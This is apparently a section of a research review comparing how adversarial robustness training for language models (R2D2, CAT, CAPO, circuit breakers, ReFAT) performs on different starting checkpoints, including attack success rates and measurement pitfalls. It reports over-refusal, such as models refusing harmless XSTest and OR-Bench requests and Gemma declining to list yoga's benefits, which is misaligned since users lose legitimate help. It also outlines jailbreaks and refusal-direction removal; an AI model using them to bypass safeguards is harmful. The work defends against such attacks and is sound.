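Standard tests of general ability did not reveal this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects that testers normally run without the chat template, R2D2 scored 61.7, slightly better than Zephyr's 60.3. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the template and asked 5,700 of the questions, R2D2 refused 308 and untreated Zephyr refused none. Zephyr trained with their own method, CAT, refused 217, but Mistral trained with CAT refused only 20.

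This might be a fault of R2D2 or a result of starting from a model that had never been trained as an assistant. Zephyr could already follow instructions before CAT began, while pretrained Mistral had to learn to during the R2D2 run. The amount of ordinary conversation doesn't explain the difference, because Xhonneux and colleagues count seven harmless examples for each harmful one in both methods.

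### What happened when R2D2 started from instruction-tuned models

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2025), Yu, Do and colleagues ran R2D2 themselves on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 to compare it with their own method, ReFAT.

ReFAT is based on the finding that chat models represent harmfulness largely along one direction in their activations. Yu and colleagues estimate this direction, the refusal feature, by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Successful jailbreaks tend to push a request's activations the opposite way, so that the request looks harmless. During training, Yu and colleagues therefore remove the direction from the activations of some harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway. They recalculate the direction every four steps because the model keeps changing,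 and they also train on ordinary conversations.

Their R2D2 run on Mistral-Instruct lowered the MT-Bench score only from 7.02 to 6.97. This is strong evidence that the 1.6-point loss in the circuit breakers table came mostly from the mismatch between the two models or their scores, not from adversarial training itself.

R2D2 still increased over-refusal when applied to the new starting checkpoints. Yu and colleagues measured this with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Mistral-Instruct complied with 92.4% of them before R2D2 and 80.0% after, and Llama-3 with 97.2% before and 90.2% after. On both models, R2D2 led to the lowest compliance of any method they tested. These results suggest that R2D2 makes models too cautious regardless of the starting checkpoint, but they can't show where the aversion to commands that Xhonneux and colleagues found came from, because XSTest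 doesn't measure it.

The two versions of R2D2 also resist different attacks. PAIR succeeded on 39.5% of requests to the version trained from Mistral-Instruct and 59.9% of requests to the downloaded model in the circuit breakers paper. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but their PAIR figures for untreated Mistral-Instruct were almost the same (69.7% and 69.5%), so these results may be roughly comparable. GCG succeeded more often against the retrained version (22.7%) than the downloaded one (7.8%), but the studies' GCG figures for the untreated model differ by 25 points, so a direct comparison means little.

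### An audit of the comparisons

The table labels each published comparison "matched" if the rival method started from the same checkpoint and "mixed" if it did not. Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks a model's internal activations to make a harmful answer more likely, and trains the model to resist these attacks. Yu and colleagues tested a version that Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2024.

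| Method and source | Date | Starting checkpoints | Rivals, and where they came from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, Mazeika and colleagues | February 2024 | Pretrained Mistral 7B | Llama 2 Chat, Zephyr and other released chat models | Mixed; Zephyr is the closest match |
| CAT, Xhonneux and colleagues | May 2024 | Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1, Zephyr-7B-beta, Llama 2 7B Chat | R2D2, downloaded | Mixed |
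| CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues | May 2024 | Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini | CAT, trained on the same two checkpoints; R2D2, downloaded | Matched for CAT, badly mixed for R2D2 |
| Circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues | June 2024 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Probes, trained on the same two checkpoints; R2D2, downloaded and shown only with Mistral | Matched for probes, mixed for R2D2 |
| ReFAT, Yu and colleagues | 2025 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | Refusal tuning and CAT, retrained on all three; R2D2, retrained on the first two | Matched |
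| ReFAT against LAT, Yu and colleagues | 2025 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LAT, downloaded as a trained Llama-3-8B | Apparently matched, but another group's data and settings |

Mixing the method with the starting checkpoint is a problem for comparisons between methods. It does not affect the before-and-after results for CAT, CAPO and circuit breakers, each measured on a single checkpoint. Xhonneux and colleagues also ran CAPO's training on Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the attacks switched off. The GCG success rate changed by only 2.5 points on either model, so the attacks were responsible for the gain in robustness, not the extra fine-tuning.

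Yu and colleagues deserve the most credit because they retrained almost every rival. They also tested refusal tuning on ReFAT's own data without removing the refusal feature, a control that the R2D2 study lacked. They report the gaps in their comparison. They could not get R2D2 to train stably on Gemma 7B, where they also ran into memory problems, and they say they downloaded LAT instead of retraining it because of limited resources.

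Even if each paper is sound, a reader who combines their results can mix the method with the starting checkpoint. In the paper that introduced CAT, "Mistral-7B" means Instruct v0.1, while the circuit breakers and ReFAT papers use v0.2. PAIR succeeds on 77.5% of prompts for the CAT version of v0.1 and on 23.3% for the circuit-breaker version of v0.2. Comparing these numbers means comparing two methods on two different checkpoints that share a name. When Yu and colleagues applied CAT to v0.2, PAIR succeeded 45.7% of the time, but they also used different prompts and judges.

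### The case for downloading a rival

Researchers have good reasons to use a released model instead of retraining, most obviously the compute it saves. Mazeika and colleagues needed 128 GPU-hours for their R2D2 run (16 hours on eight high-end GPUs), which is already a lot for a baseline. Xhonneux and colleagues timed a single R2D2 update at about 26 minutes on one GPU and assumed 2,000 updates, which comes to roughly 870 GPU-hours per checkpoint. Running R2D2 on all five of their models would have taken more than twice the 1,904 GPU-hours they report for their entire project. The two estimates differ partly because the R2D2 paper reports 500 updates.

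Faithfulness to the original method may matter more. A released model has the settings its developers chose, whereas a competitor who retrains the method may do it badly. Yu and colleagues' R2D2 run on Llama-3 lowered the GCG success rate only from 27.1% to 22.5%, which is surprisingly little for a method that trains against GCG. R2D2 may do less for a model that already refuses well, or it may have needed different settings on Llama-3, as it may have on Gemma. Retraining a baseline removes the checkpoint confound but can introduce another, because some methods may receive more effort than others.

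A widely reused model also helps to calibrate studies against each other. Three groups measured R2D2 under PAIR and got 57.5%, 59.9% and 60%, which suggests that their versions of the attack are about equally strong. The released version is also the right one to test for someone who only wants to know which available model to deploy.

Xhonneux and colleagues could have kept the downloaded R2D2 and also run CAT from pretrained Mistral 7B, R2D2's starting checkpoint. CAT already trains on UltraChat conversations, as R2D2 does, and at the speed they report, its 780 updates take about 42 minutes on one GPU. The run might have needed more updates to teach the model to chat, but it would still have used far less compute than retraining R2D2. Circuit breakers are harder to run from a pretrained model, because the method is designed to preserve the starting checkpoint's ordinary behaviour, and a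 pretrained model does not yet behave as an assistant. For that comparison, someone would have to run R2D2 from Mistral-Instruct and test it against the same attacks as the circuit-breaker model. Yu and colleagues ran R2D2 from Mistral-Instruct, but did not include circuit breakers among their baselines.

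## Why does existing safety tuning change what further training achieves?

Comparing methods across different starting checkpoints can mislead because a method may add more protection to some models than to others, for several reasons. Some training objectives refer to the starting model, and researchers adjust the training recipe for each model. Some methods work on refusals that the model has already learned, and the refusal sentence used in training may clash with the way the model normally refuses. These mechanisms range from documented to speculative.

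### Objectives that refer to the starting model

CAPO, the preference-tuning version of continuous adversarial training, shows the dependence most clearly. Its training data pair each harmful request x with a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ. Call the difference between the log-probabilities of y and ŷ the model's margin. If the margin is positive, the model is more likely to write the refusal. If it is negative, the model is more likely to write the harmful answer. The starting checkpoint f₀ has this margin on the plain request:

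M₀ = log f₀(y | x) − log f₀(ŷ | x)

The model in training, f, has this margin after an attack δ has shifted the request's embeddings:

M = log f(y | x + δ) − log f(ŷ | x + δ)

For each example, the loss that Xhonneux and colleagues use is (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant they choose and

h = log [f(y | x + δ) / f₀(y | x)] − log [f(ŷ | x + δ) / f₀(ŷ | x)]

Regrouping the four terms gives h = M − M₀. A square is smallest when it equals zero, so the loss reaches its minimum at

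M = M₀ + 1/(2β)

This is a derivation from their equation, not a result they report. It omits the minus sign they print in front of the loss. That sign is correct for an older form of the objective, which training maximises, but with the squared form it would push the model away from the target.

With β = 0.25, the value in their table of CAPO settings, 1/(2β) equals 2. Take two invented checkpoints, with margins of +8 and −3 on some harmful request:

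| | Checkpoint that refuses | Checkpoint that complies |
|---|---|---|
| Margin on the plain request, before training | +8 (refusal about 3,000 times as likely) | −3 (harmful answer about 20 times as likely) |
| Target margin under attack | +10 (refusal about 22,000 times as likely) | −1 (harmful answer about 2.7 times as likely) |

Even if training meets its objective exactly, the second model still prefers the harmful answer. Its margin would be positive only if β were below 1/6, and β would have to be about 0.04 to match the first model's margin of +10.

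The derivation has limits. The margin compares two particular strings, so a model with a negative margin may still refuse with different wording. Training also ends after a fixed number of passes, and all requests share one set of weights, so few examples will match the target exactly.

Experiments support only the 1/(2β) term. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B with different values of β, larger values made the model easier to attack with GCG and raised its MMLU score. This fits the formula, in which a larger β sets a smaller target for the rise in the margin. Testing the M₀ term would require running CAPO with a single β on checkpoints whose margins are known to differ, and they report no such experiment.

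Xhonneux and colleagues leave the reference model unattacked because attacking it made training unstable. They suspect this is because M₀ already gives the safe answer a roughly desirable probability. That is plausible for Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, the two checkpoints on which they report CAPO. On politely worded harmful requests with no attack, ASR was 5% for Gemma 2B and 25% for Phi-3-mini, but 42.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and 52.5% for Zephyr. They report no CAPO results for Mistral, and the text has the letter X in place of its β value. They also mention a remedy from the original work on preference tuning, which is to fine-tune the model on the preferred answers first. For CAPO, that would mean refusal tuning before robustness training.

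CAT, by contrast, sets absolute targets. Its loss raises the log-probability of the refusal under attack and lowers that of the harmful answer, but each effect nearly stops once the answer concerned passes a cut-off. For most checkpoints the cut-offs are 0.5 for the refusal's loss and −5 for the harmful answer's log-probability. If they apply to each whole answer, training has little further effect beyond a margin of about 4.5, so both invented checkpoints would move toward that margin regardless of where they started.

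Both loss terms in circuit breaker training compare the model's representations with those of a frozen copy of the starting model. On harmful text, the objective therefore pushes the representations away from the frozen copy's, without specifying what they should become.

Zou and colleagues also tried versions of the loss that push harmful representations towards a random direction. On Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, keeping one random direction gave an average ASR of 2.8% over six attacks, and redrawing it at each step gave 6.1%, compared with 7.0% for the standard loss. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the fixed-direction version failed to converge, and the redrawn version gave 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the standard loss. The best loss therefore differed between the two models. These results do not show whether safety tuning is the reason, because the models also differ in pretraining.

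The method in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) depends on the starting model's existing refusals. The attacked model writes an answer, and at each token it is trained to match the probabilities of a frozen copy that is given the request without the attack. This extends the model's unattacked behaviour to attacked requests, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues exclude any request that the frozen copy complies with. Based on the direct-request figures of Mazeika and colleagues, that rule would keep all 200 standard requests for Llama 2 7B Chat but only about 34 for Zephyr.

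Researchers can optionally tell the frozen copy that the request is harmful and that it must refuse. This may bring back some of the excluded requests, but probably fewer on weakly tuned models. Xu and colleagues found that a similar reminder helped Mistral-Instruct v0.2 much less than Llama-3.

Further training can also target the gaps that earlier safety tuning left. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compare a safety-tuned model with its pretrained version and find the tokens to which the pretrained model still gives a higher probability. They treat these tokens as signs of unfinished safety learning and concentrate further training on them. The attack success rate fell by 48% to 98% on Llama and Qwen models. The tokens the method targets depend on how thoroughly the developer tuned the checkpoint.

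### Recipes adjusted for each checkpoint

Researchers often change a method's settings and data from one checkpoint to the next. The clearest example is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for which Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some harmful examples and added refusals to the harmless data. Circuit breaker training needs text that puts the model into the internal state in which it writes harmful answers, but a harmful request tends to put Llama-3 into a refusing state.

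Zou and colleagues tested both changes on Llama-3, one at a time. Removing the requests lowered average ASR from 5.8% to 2.5%. Adding refusals raised it from 0.6% to 2.5%, but without them the model lost some of its general capabilities. Neither test shows what the unmodified Mistral recipe would do on Llama-3. They did not try the changes on Mistral because, according to their appendix, the model "is not trained with refusal mechanisms", although their results table labels it "Refusal Trained".

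Other settings also differed between the two checkpoints. Zou and colleagues set α, the overall weight of the training loss, to 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama-3. Their attack on internal representations used a strength of 0.65 on Mistral and 1.0 on Llama-3, so both the training and the test differed between the two models.

Circuit breaker training also made Llama-3 refuse more ordinary requests than it did Mistral. Out of 500 such requests, the share refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. The extra refusals in Llama-3's training data may have contributed to its larger increase, but nobody has tested this.

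Xhonneux and colleagues also changed CAT's settings between models:

| Starting checkpoint | Attack radius | Attack step size | Passes through the data | Cut-off for the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.001 | 5 | −5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.1 or 0.3 | 0.001 | 5 | −5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 5 | −5 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.075 | 0.0001 | 5 | −5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 2 | −7.5 |

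Gemma and Phi-3-mini have two radii listed because the paper's main text gives 0.1 and its appendix gives 0.3. Llama 2 Chat had less than half as much training as the others. It also had a stricter cut-off, so CAT's pressure fades at a margin of 7 rather than about 4.5.

Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, varying the radius and β. The results ranged from a robust model with no usefulness left to one that was less robust than Gemma before this training. Settings that work well on one checkpoint could therefore make the same method look poor on another.

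Training recipes change with the checkpoint. For circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3's existing refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues give no such reason for CAT. Llama 2 Chat, which had been through several rounds of red teaming, got the most unusual settings, but this only suggests that its earlier safety tuning was the reason.

Some of the difference may come from the model's embedding matrix, which holds its token embeddings, rather than from its safety tuning. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) prove an upper limit on the error under attack after CAT. This limit is small when the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, are neither very large nor very small.

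The proof covers only linear transformers, a simplified kind of model, trained on regression problems. Fu and Wang then added a penalty to CAT's objective for uneven singular values in the embedding matrix, and got a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six real language models. The embedding matrix comes with the starting checkpoint, so two checkpoints that refuse equally often might still respond differently to CAT, though this extension to real models is a conjecture.

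### The refusal direction

Some robustness training methods act directly on the mechanism that makes a model refuse. The best-known account of that mechanism is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which covers 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations. At each layer, and at each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, they computed

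r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

They then used separate instructions to pick the candidate r that best controlled refusal. To remove it from an activation x, they scaled r to length 1, giving r̂, and computed

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

The product r̂ · x measures how much of x points along the direction, and the subtraction takes out exactly that much.

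Removing the direction made the models comply with many of 100 harmful requests, almost all of which they had previously refused. Adding it to the activations made them refuse 100 harmless ones. In one example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga and called them potentially dangerous. These interventions show that the direction causes refusals.

Arditi and colleagues then edited the models' weights so that no layer could write to the direction. Without a system prompt, the edited Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench test requests, compared with 22.6% with its default system prompt. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference (74.8% without it and 79.2% with it).

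The 13 models in the study had all been tuned to refuse. They did not include Mistral-Instruct or Zephyr, so the study does not show how strong the direction is in a checkpoint with little refusal tuning.

Later work has complicated this picture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals of tasks the model cannot do, and finds that they have different directions with a shared core. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews two other results. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, and may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

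A weakly tuned model may detect that a request is harmful but have learned only a weak link between detecting harm and refusing. Robustness training could then work by strengthening that link, whereas in a strongly tuned model it would mainly protect a link that is already strong. This is a conjecture, and no study has compared the two cases directly.

### Refusal feature training on three checkpoints

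This direction is the refusal feature that Yu and colleagues use in ReFAT. Before any training, they tested its role in attacks on their three checkpoints, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B. When they reset the feature to the value it normally has on harmful requests, most of the attacks that had succeeded failed.

The table compares ReFAT with the paper's plain refusal tuning on the same data. It gives ASR in percent, averaged over three judges. The last column shows results for an attack that removes the refusal feature while the model answers.

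| Starting checkpoint and training | No attack | Human jailbreaks | PAIR | GCG | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, untreated | 10.4 | 7.1 | 29.9 | 27.1 | 53.3 |
| with refusal tuning | 4.9 | 7.2 | 29.1 | 28.3 | 50.8 |
| with ReFAT | 7.6 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, untreated | 41.1 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 63.5 | 85.6 |
| with refusal tuning | 13.5 | 15.3 | 43.4 | 57.5 | 70.0 |
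| with ReFAT | 5.8 | 6.5 | 21.8 | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| Gemma 7B, untreated | 28.7 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 61.4 | 92.8 |
| with refusal tuning | 5.1 | 9.9 | 29.5 | 54.7 | 44.2 |
| with ReFAT | 5.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 11.6 | 18.8 |

The refusal-tuning rows are the best direct evidence that a checkpoint's history changes what further training adds. Tuning on the same data lowered the success rate of human jailbreaks by 58 points on Mistral and not at all on Llama-3, partly because these jailbreaks rarely worked on Llama-3 to begin with. But PAIR succeeded on 29.9% of requests to untreated Llama-3, which left plenty of room for improvement, and refusal tuning still lowered this by less than a point, compared with 26 points on Mistral. Meta had probably already taught Llama-3 most of what the refusal-tuning examples contain.

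ReFAT lowered PAIR's success rate by 18 points on Llama-3, 48 on Mistral and 30 on Gemma. Most of the difference between models comes from the refusal tuning included in ReFAT. Removing the refusal feature during training lowered the success rate by 18, 22 and 21 points more than refusal tuning alone did. With 400 requests, each success rate has a margin of error of up to about 5 points, so these three additional reductions may be the same.

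The pattern does not hold for GCG, where the further gains were 15 points on Llama-3, 41 on Mistral and 43 on Gemma. Llama-3 also had much less room to improve, since GCG's success rate after refusal tuning was 28.3% against Llama-3, compared with 57.5% against Mistral and 54.7% against Gemma.

ReFAT sharply reduced ASR under every attack on Mistral-Instruct, which complied with 41% of requests without any attack. This suggests that ReFAT does not need a strong refusal mechanism in the starting checkpoint. It may have built part of that mechanism during training, because it trains the model to refuse and keeps recalculating the refusal feature. However, PAIR still succeeded on 21.8% of requests to Mistral after ReFAT, about twice the rate for Llama-3 or Gemma. A weaker starting mechanism could explain this gap, but so could many other differences between the models. Yu and colleagues did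 not try ReFAT on Zephyr or on a pretrained model, where the refusals would be weaker still.

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies latent adversarial training to just 66 statements from personality tests. None of the statements concerns harmful requests, yet ASR fell to near zero for direct requests and five jailbreak methods. This may be because the training made the starting checkpoint's existing refusals harder to bypass, though the paper does not claim this. Repeating the training on a model that had never learned to refuse could test this explanation.

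### The wording of the refusal

R2D2 and CAT teach every model the same fixed refusal, which in CAT is "Sorry, I can't do that". Safety-tuned models often already have their own refusal wording. In Yu and colleagues' examples, the standard refusal of Llama-3-8B-Instruct begins "I cannot provide". Training such a model on CAT's sentence may go partly toward rewording refusals that were already adequate. A model that already refuses in similar words would need less change.

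The mismatch would also distort CAPO's margin. M₀ uses the starting model's probability of the fixed sentence, not of refusing in general, so a model that nearly always refuses, but with different wording, can have a low M₀ and get a low target. The target would then be a poor measure of how safe the checkpoint was. This follows from the loss, but Xhonneux and colleagues do not report margins, so the size of the effect is unknown.

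ReFAT's training data may contain another kind of mismatch. To limit over-refusal, Yu and colleagues included 150 XSTest requests with answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so Mistral and Gemma, unlike Llama-3, learned from another model's answers. Compliance with 100 other XSTest requests changed from 97.2% to 97.6% on Llama-3, 92.4% to 88.4% on Mistral and 89.2% to 88.7% on Gemma. The drop on Mistral would fit a mismatch, but a change of 4 points on 100 requests could easily be chance.

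Akhondzadeh and colleagues object more broadly that training on a fixed refusal teaches the model what to write after each part of that refusal, but not what to do after it has begun a harmful answer. They prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always abandons a harmful answer it has begun and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour after one opening is independent of its behaviour after another. Real networks use the same weights for both, so the proof shows that the training objective allows either behaviour, but not which one a trained model will have.

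They tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by making trained versions of the model continue from the first few tokens of 59 harmful answers the untreated model had given. One version had been through distributional adversarial training (DAT), which trains on a fixed refusal and uses a more varied set of harmful prompts. It often complied or produced broken text after the forced opening. The version trained on the frozen copy's own probabilities refused or deflected more often at every opening length tested.

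The two versions differed in more than the wording of their refusals, because the second also learned from answers it had written under attack. Training each checkpoint once on a fixed refusal and once on its own usual refusal, with everything else equal, would isolate the effect of the wording. None of the papers discussed here reports such an experiment, so the idea that a clash in style weakens robustness training remains a conjecture.

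### Studies that vary earlier safety training

To test the effect of existing safety tuning directly, researchers would give copies of one pretrained model different amounts of refusal tuning, then apply the same robustness training to each. No published study appears to have done this, though several have done part of it.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares checkpoints from successive training stages of Tülu 3, a family of language models. The checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning was the most robust, and GCG and PAIR could not reach a 50% success rate against it within the computing budget. Robustness fell after the later stages, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Since all the checkpoints come from one pipeline, pretraining cannot explain the difference. Further tuning can evidently make a model easier to attack, so the choice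 of checkpoint matters even within one family. But the comparison involves no robustness training, so it doesn't show which checkpoint would benefit most from it.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) varies the safety content of the pretraining data and measures attack success rate (ASR) after pretraining, after safety tuning, and after further fine-tuning on harmless data. Models with safety pretraining started with a lower ASR, which rose less after the harmless fine-tuning. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) finds that the choice of safety data in pretraining also affects how well refusals survive removal of the refusal direction. Neither comparison includes robustness training.

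*Deep Ignorance* (2025) comes closer because it uses circuit breakers, alone and with latent adversarial training, in a study of filtered pretraining data. However, filtering changes what a model learns about a subject in pretraining, not how much refusal tuning it gets afterwards. The study also focuses mainly on tampering, in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards.

Other studies apply one treatment to several released models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that Deep Alignment, which trains a model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun, made Llama-2 more robust but also more prone to over-refusal. On Gemma-2, it did little against attacks that reword the request, with AutoDAN succeeding 92% of the time before the training and 94% after. Llama-2 and Gemma-2 also differ in pretraining data, architecture and instruction tuning, so the different results can't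 be attributed to safety tuning alone. The same problem affects Yu and colleagues' comparison of Llama-3, Mistral and Gemma.

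## How should a gain be measured when the starting points differ?

Researchers can use at least four measures to compare how well a method lowers the attack success rate (ASR) on two starting checkpoints. In the published results for circuit breakers, the method worked better on Mistral by two of these measures and better on Llama-3 by the other two.

### Four measures

Write p₀ for the untreated ASR and p₁ for the ASR after training, both as fractions between 0 and 1.

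- **Final ASR** is p₁. It ignores the starting point, so a method gets credit for any safety the checkpoint already had.
- **Fall in percentage points** is 100 × (p₀ − p₁). It treats a method as equally good on two checkpoints if it stops the same number of attacks per hundred tried.
- **Relative reduction** is (p₀ − p₁) / p₀. It treats a method as equally good if it stops the same share of the attacks that used to succeed.
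- **Change in log-odds** is ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] − ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)]. The odds are the number of successful attacks for each failed one.

The log-odds measure assumes that each request has a hidden resistance to attack, that these resistances are spread along an S-shaped curve, and that training adds the same amount of resistance to every request. The same addition then lowers ASR a lot in the middle of the curve and only a little near the ends. A drop of 1 in log-odds takes an ASR of 50% down to 27%, but an ASR of 5% only to 2%.

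The table applies the four measures to the averages that Zou and colleagues report over ten test conditions (nine attacks and one run with no attack).

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Better result on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated ASR | 76.7% | 38.1% | |
| Final ASR | 9.8% | 3.8% | Llama-3 |
| Fall in points | 66.9 | 34.3 | Mistral |
| Relative reduction | 87% | 90% | Llama-3, narrowly |
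| Change in log-odds | 3.4 | 2.7 | Mistral |

Zou and colleagues report the relative reductions in attack success, which make the method look about equally good on both models. But the comparison can change if one counts safe outcomes instead of successful attacks. Safe outcomes rose from 23.3% to 90.2% on Mistral, nearly a fourfold increase, and from 61.9% to 96.2% on Llama-3, an increase of just over half. By that count Mistral gained far more. The change in log-odds is the same size whichever outcome one counts.

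One way to test the assumptions is to use the gain on one checkpoint to predict the result on the other. Applying Mistral's 66.9-point fall to Llama-3 predicts −28.8%, which is impossible, so the percentage-point difference fails the test. Applying Mistral's relative reduction predicts 4.9%, and applying its change in log-odds predicts 2.0%, against an actual 3.8%. From Llama-3 to Mistral, relative reduction predicts 7.7% and log-odds 17.4%, against an actual 9.8%. Relative reduction comes closer both times, but two checkpoints are only weak evidence.

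### Where the starting points happen to match

The averages don't show that Llama-3 was much safer than Mistral in only some of the tests. Prefilling, the embedding-space attack and an attack on internal representations succeeded at similar rates on both untreated models, so these three can be separated from the other seven conditions.

| | Mistral, before → after | Llama-3, before → after | Fall in points | Relative reduction |
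|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three attacks with similar starting points | 86.9% → 8.9% | 85.5% → 7.2% | 78.0 and 78.3 | 90% and 92% |
| Other seven conditions | 72.4% → 10.1% | 17.8% → 2.4% | 62.2 and 15.4 | 86% and 86% |

In the first row, every measure gives nearly the same result for the two models. The measures disagree only in the second row, where Llama-3 had much less room to improve. The fall in points is larger on Mistral in nine of the ten individual conditions. The exception is the attack on internal representations, the only one that worked better on untreated Llama-3 than on untreated Mistral. The fall in points therefore mostly reflects where each model started.

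This grouping was chosen after seeing the results, and the attack on internal representations ran at a different strength on each model. Even so, the grouping suggests that circuit breakers worked about equally well on the two checkpoints in this study.

A second study, *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), found something quite different. It compares its method with circuit breakers, which were trained on three checkpoints and tested over three runs. Its attack success rate (ASR) is the mean of a black-box average and a white-box average, where white-box attacks use the model's weights.

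| Checkpoint | ASR before → after | Fall in points | Relative reduction | Change in log-odds | Over-refusal before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 | 46.1% → 9.3% | 36.8 | 80% | 2.1 | 13.5% → 37.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 13.7% → 7.5% | 6.2 | 45% | 0.7 | 40.3% → 45.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.1% → 16.9% | 1.2 | 7% | 0.1 | 15.1% → 15.6% |

All three measures of gain now rank Mistral first and Qwen last. A lack of room to improve can't explain Qwen's result, since Qwen started with a higher ASR than Llama-3 and improved less. Another method in the same comparison, direct preference optimization, lowered Qwen's ASR to 6.3%, so a larger reduction was possible. The training recipe may be the cause, because the paper gives strength settings for Llama-3 and Mistral, the same values that Zou and colleagues used, but none for Qwen. Whatever the cause, the near-equal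 relative reductions in the original study did not recur in this one.

### Too few successes to count

A floor effect occurs when attacks on the starting checkpoint succeed so rarely that no training method can show much improvement. Suppose a researcher tests a model on the same prompts before and after training, and every result that changes goes from a successful attack to a failed one. If training had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. Five changes would then all go in the same direction about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. By the usual 5% standard, even the effect of a perfect defence can't be distinguished from chance unless at least six attacks succeeded before training.

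The six successes needed to show a significant gain are 15% of 40 prompts and 6% of 100. In the study by Xhonneux and colleagues, untreated Gemma 2B complied with only two of the 40 direct requests (5%), so no training method could have shown a significant gain on them. The same applies to AutoDAN on Llama 2 7B Chat in HarmBench, which had one success in 200 requests (0.5%).

Log-odds are also undefined when the ASR is zero, which happens in three of the 20 results for circuit breakers in the study by Zou and colleagues. The usual fix is to add half a success and half a failure to the counts. Zero successes in 100 prompts then gives log-odds of −5.3, while zero in 400 gives −6.7. The calculated gain therefore grows with the size of the test even though the model's behavior is the same.

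A model sometimes scores zero because the test samples too few responses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any attack. With one response per request, their strictest judge found no harmful answers. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A manual check put the figure nearer 42%, though they call that check informal and claim no statistical significance for their results.

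The measured gain from the same training also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If training cuts the chance of success on each attempt from 10% to 1%, and attempts are independent, the relative reduction with one attempt is 90%. With 100 attempts, the attacker succeeds almost always before training and 63% of the time after it, so the relative reduction is only 37%.

### Attacks that nearly always succeed

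An attack can also be so strong that it succeeds against every model. Zou and colleagues measured attack success rates of 15.7% for their Mistral circuit-breaker model and 9.6% for the Llama-3 one under their own version of an embedding-space attack. In July 2024, a re-evaluation with stronger embedding-space attacks reached 100% on both. At that rate neither model shows any gain, so the test can't be used to tell which checkpoint benefited more. It does show that the protection fails against an attacker with access to the embeddings, but it is little evidence about attackers who can only type prompts.

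Ceilings also hide differences between untreated models. In HarmBench, GCG breaks Mistral-Instruct v0.2 and Zephyr almost equally often. One may take much more effort to break than the other, but that difference wouldn't show in an ASR close to 100%.

### What the gain costs

Lowering ASR may also make a model less useful, and measuring that loss requires a baseline too. Zou and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability on either checkpoint. The average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 on Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 on Llama-3. The effect on over-refusal is less clear.

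*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a post by outside researchers who tested the released models, found that the Llama-3 model's refusal rate on harmless prompts rose from 4% to 38.5%. The prompts came from *OR-Bench*, a set of 80,000 harmless requests written to sound like ones a model should refuse. Zou and colleagues found a rise of only 4 points for the same model on WildChat, a dataset of ordinary user requests. The two results are compatible, since few ordinary requests sound dangerous. The post's figure is a fair warning about borderline requests, but it would greatly overstate how often an ordinary user is refused.

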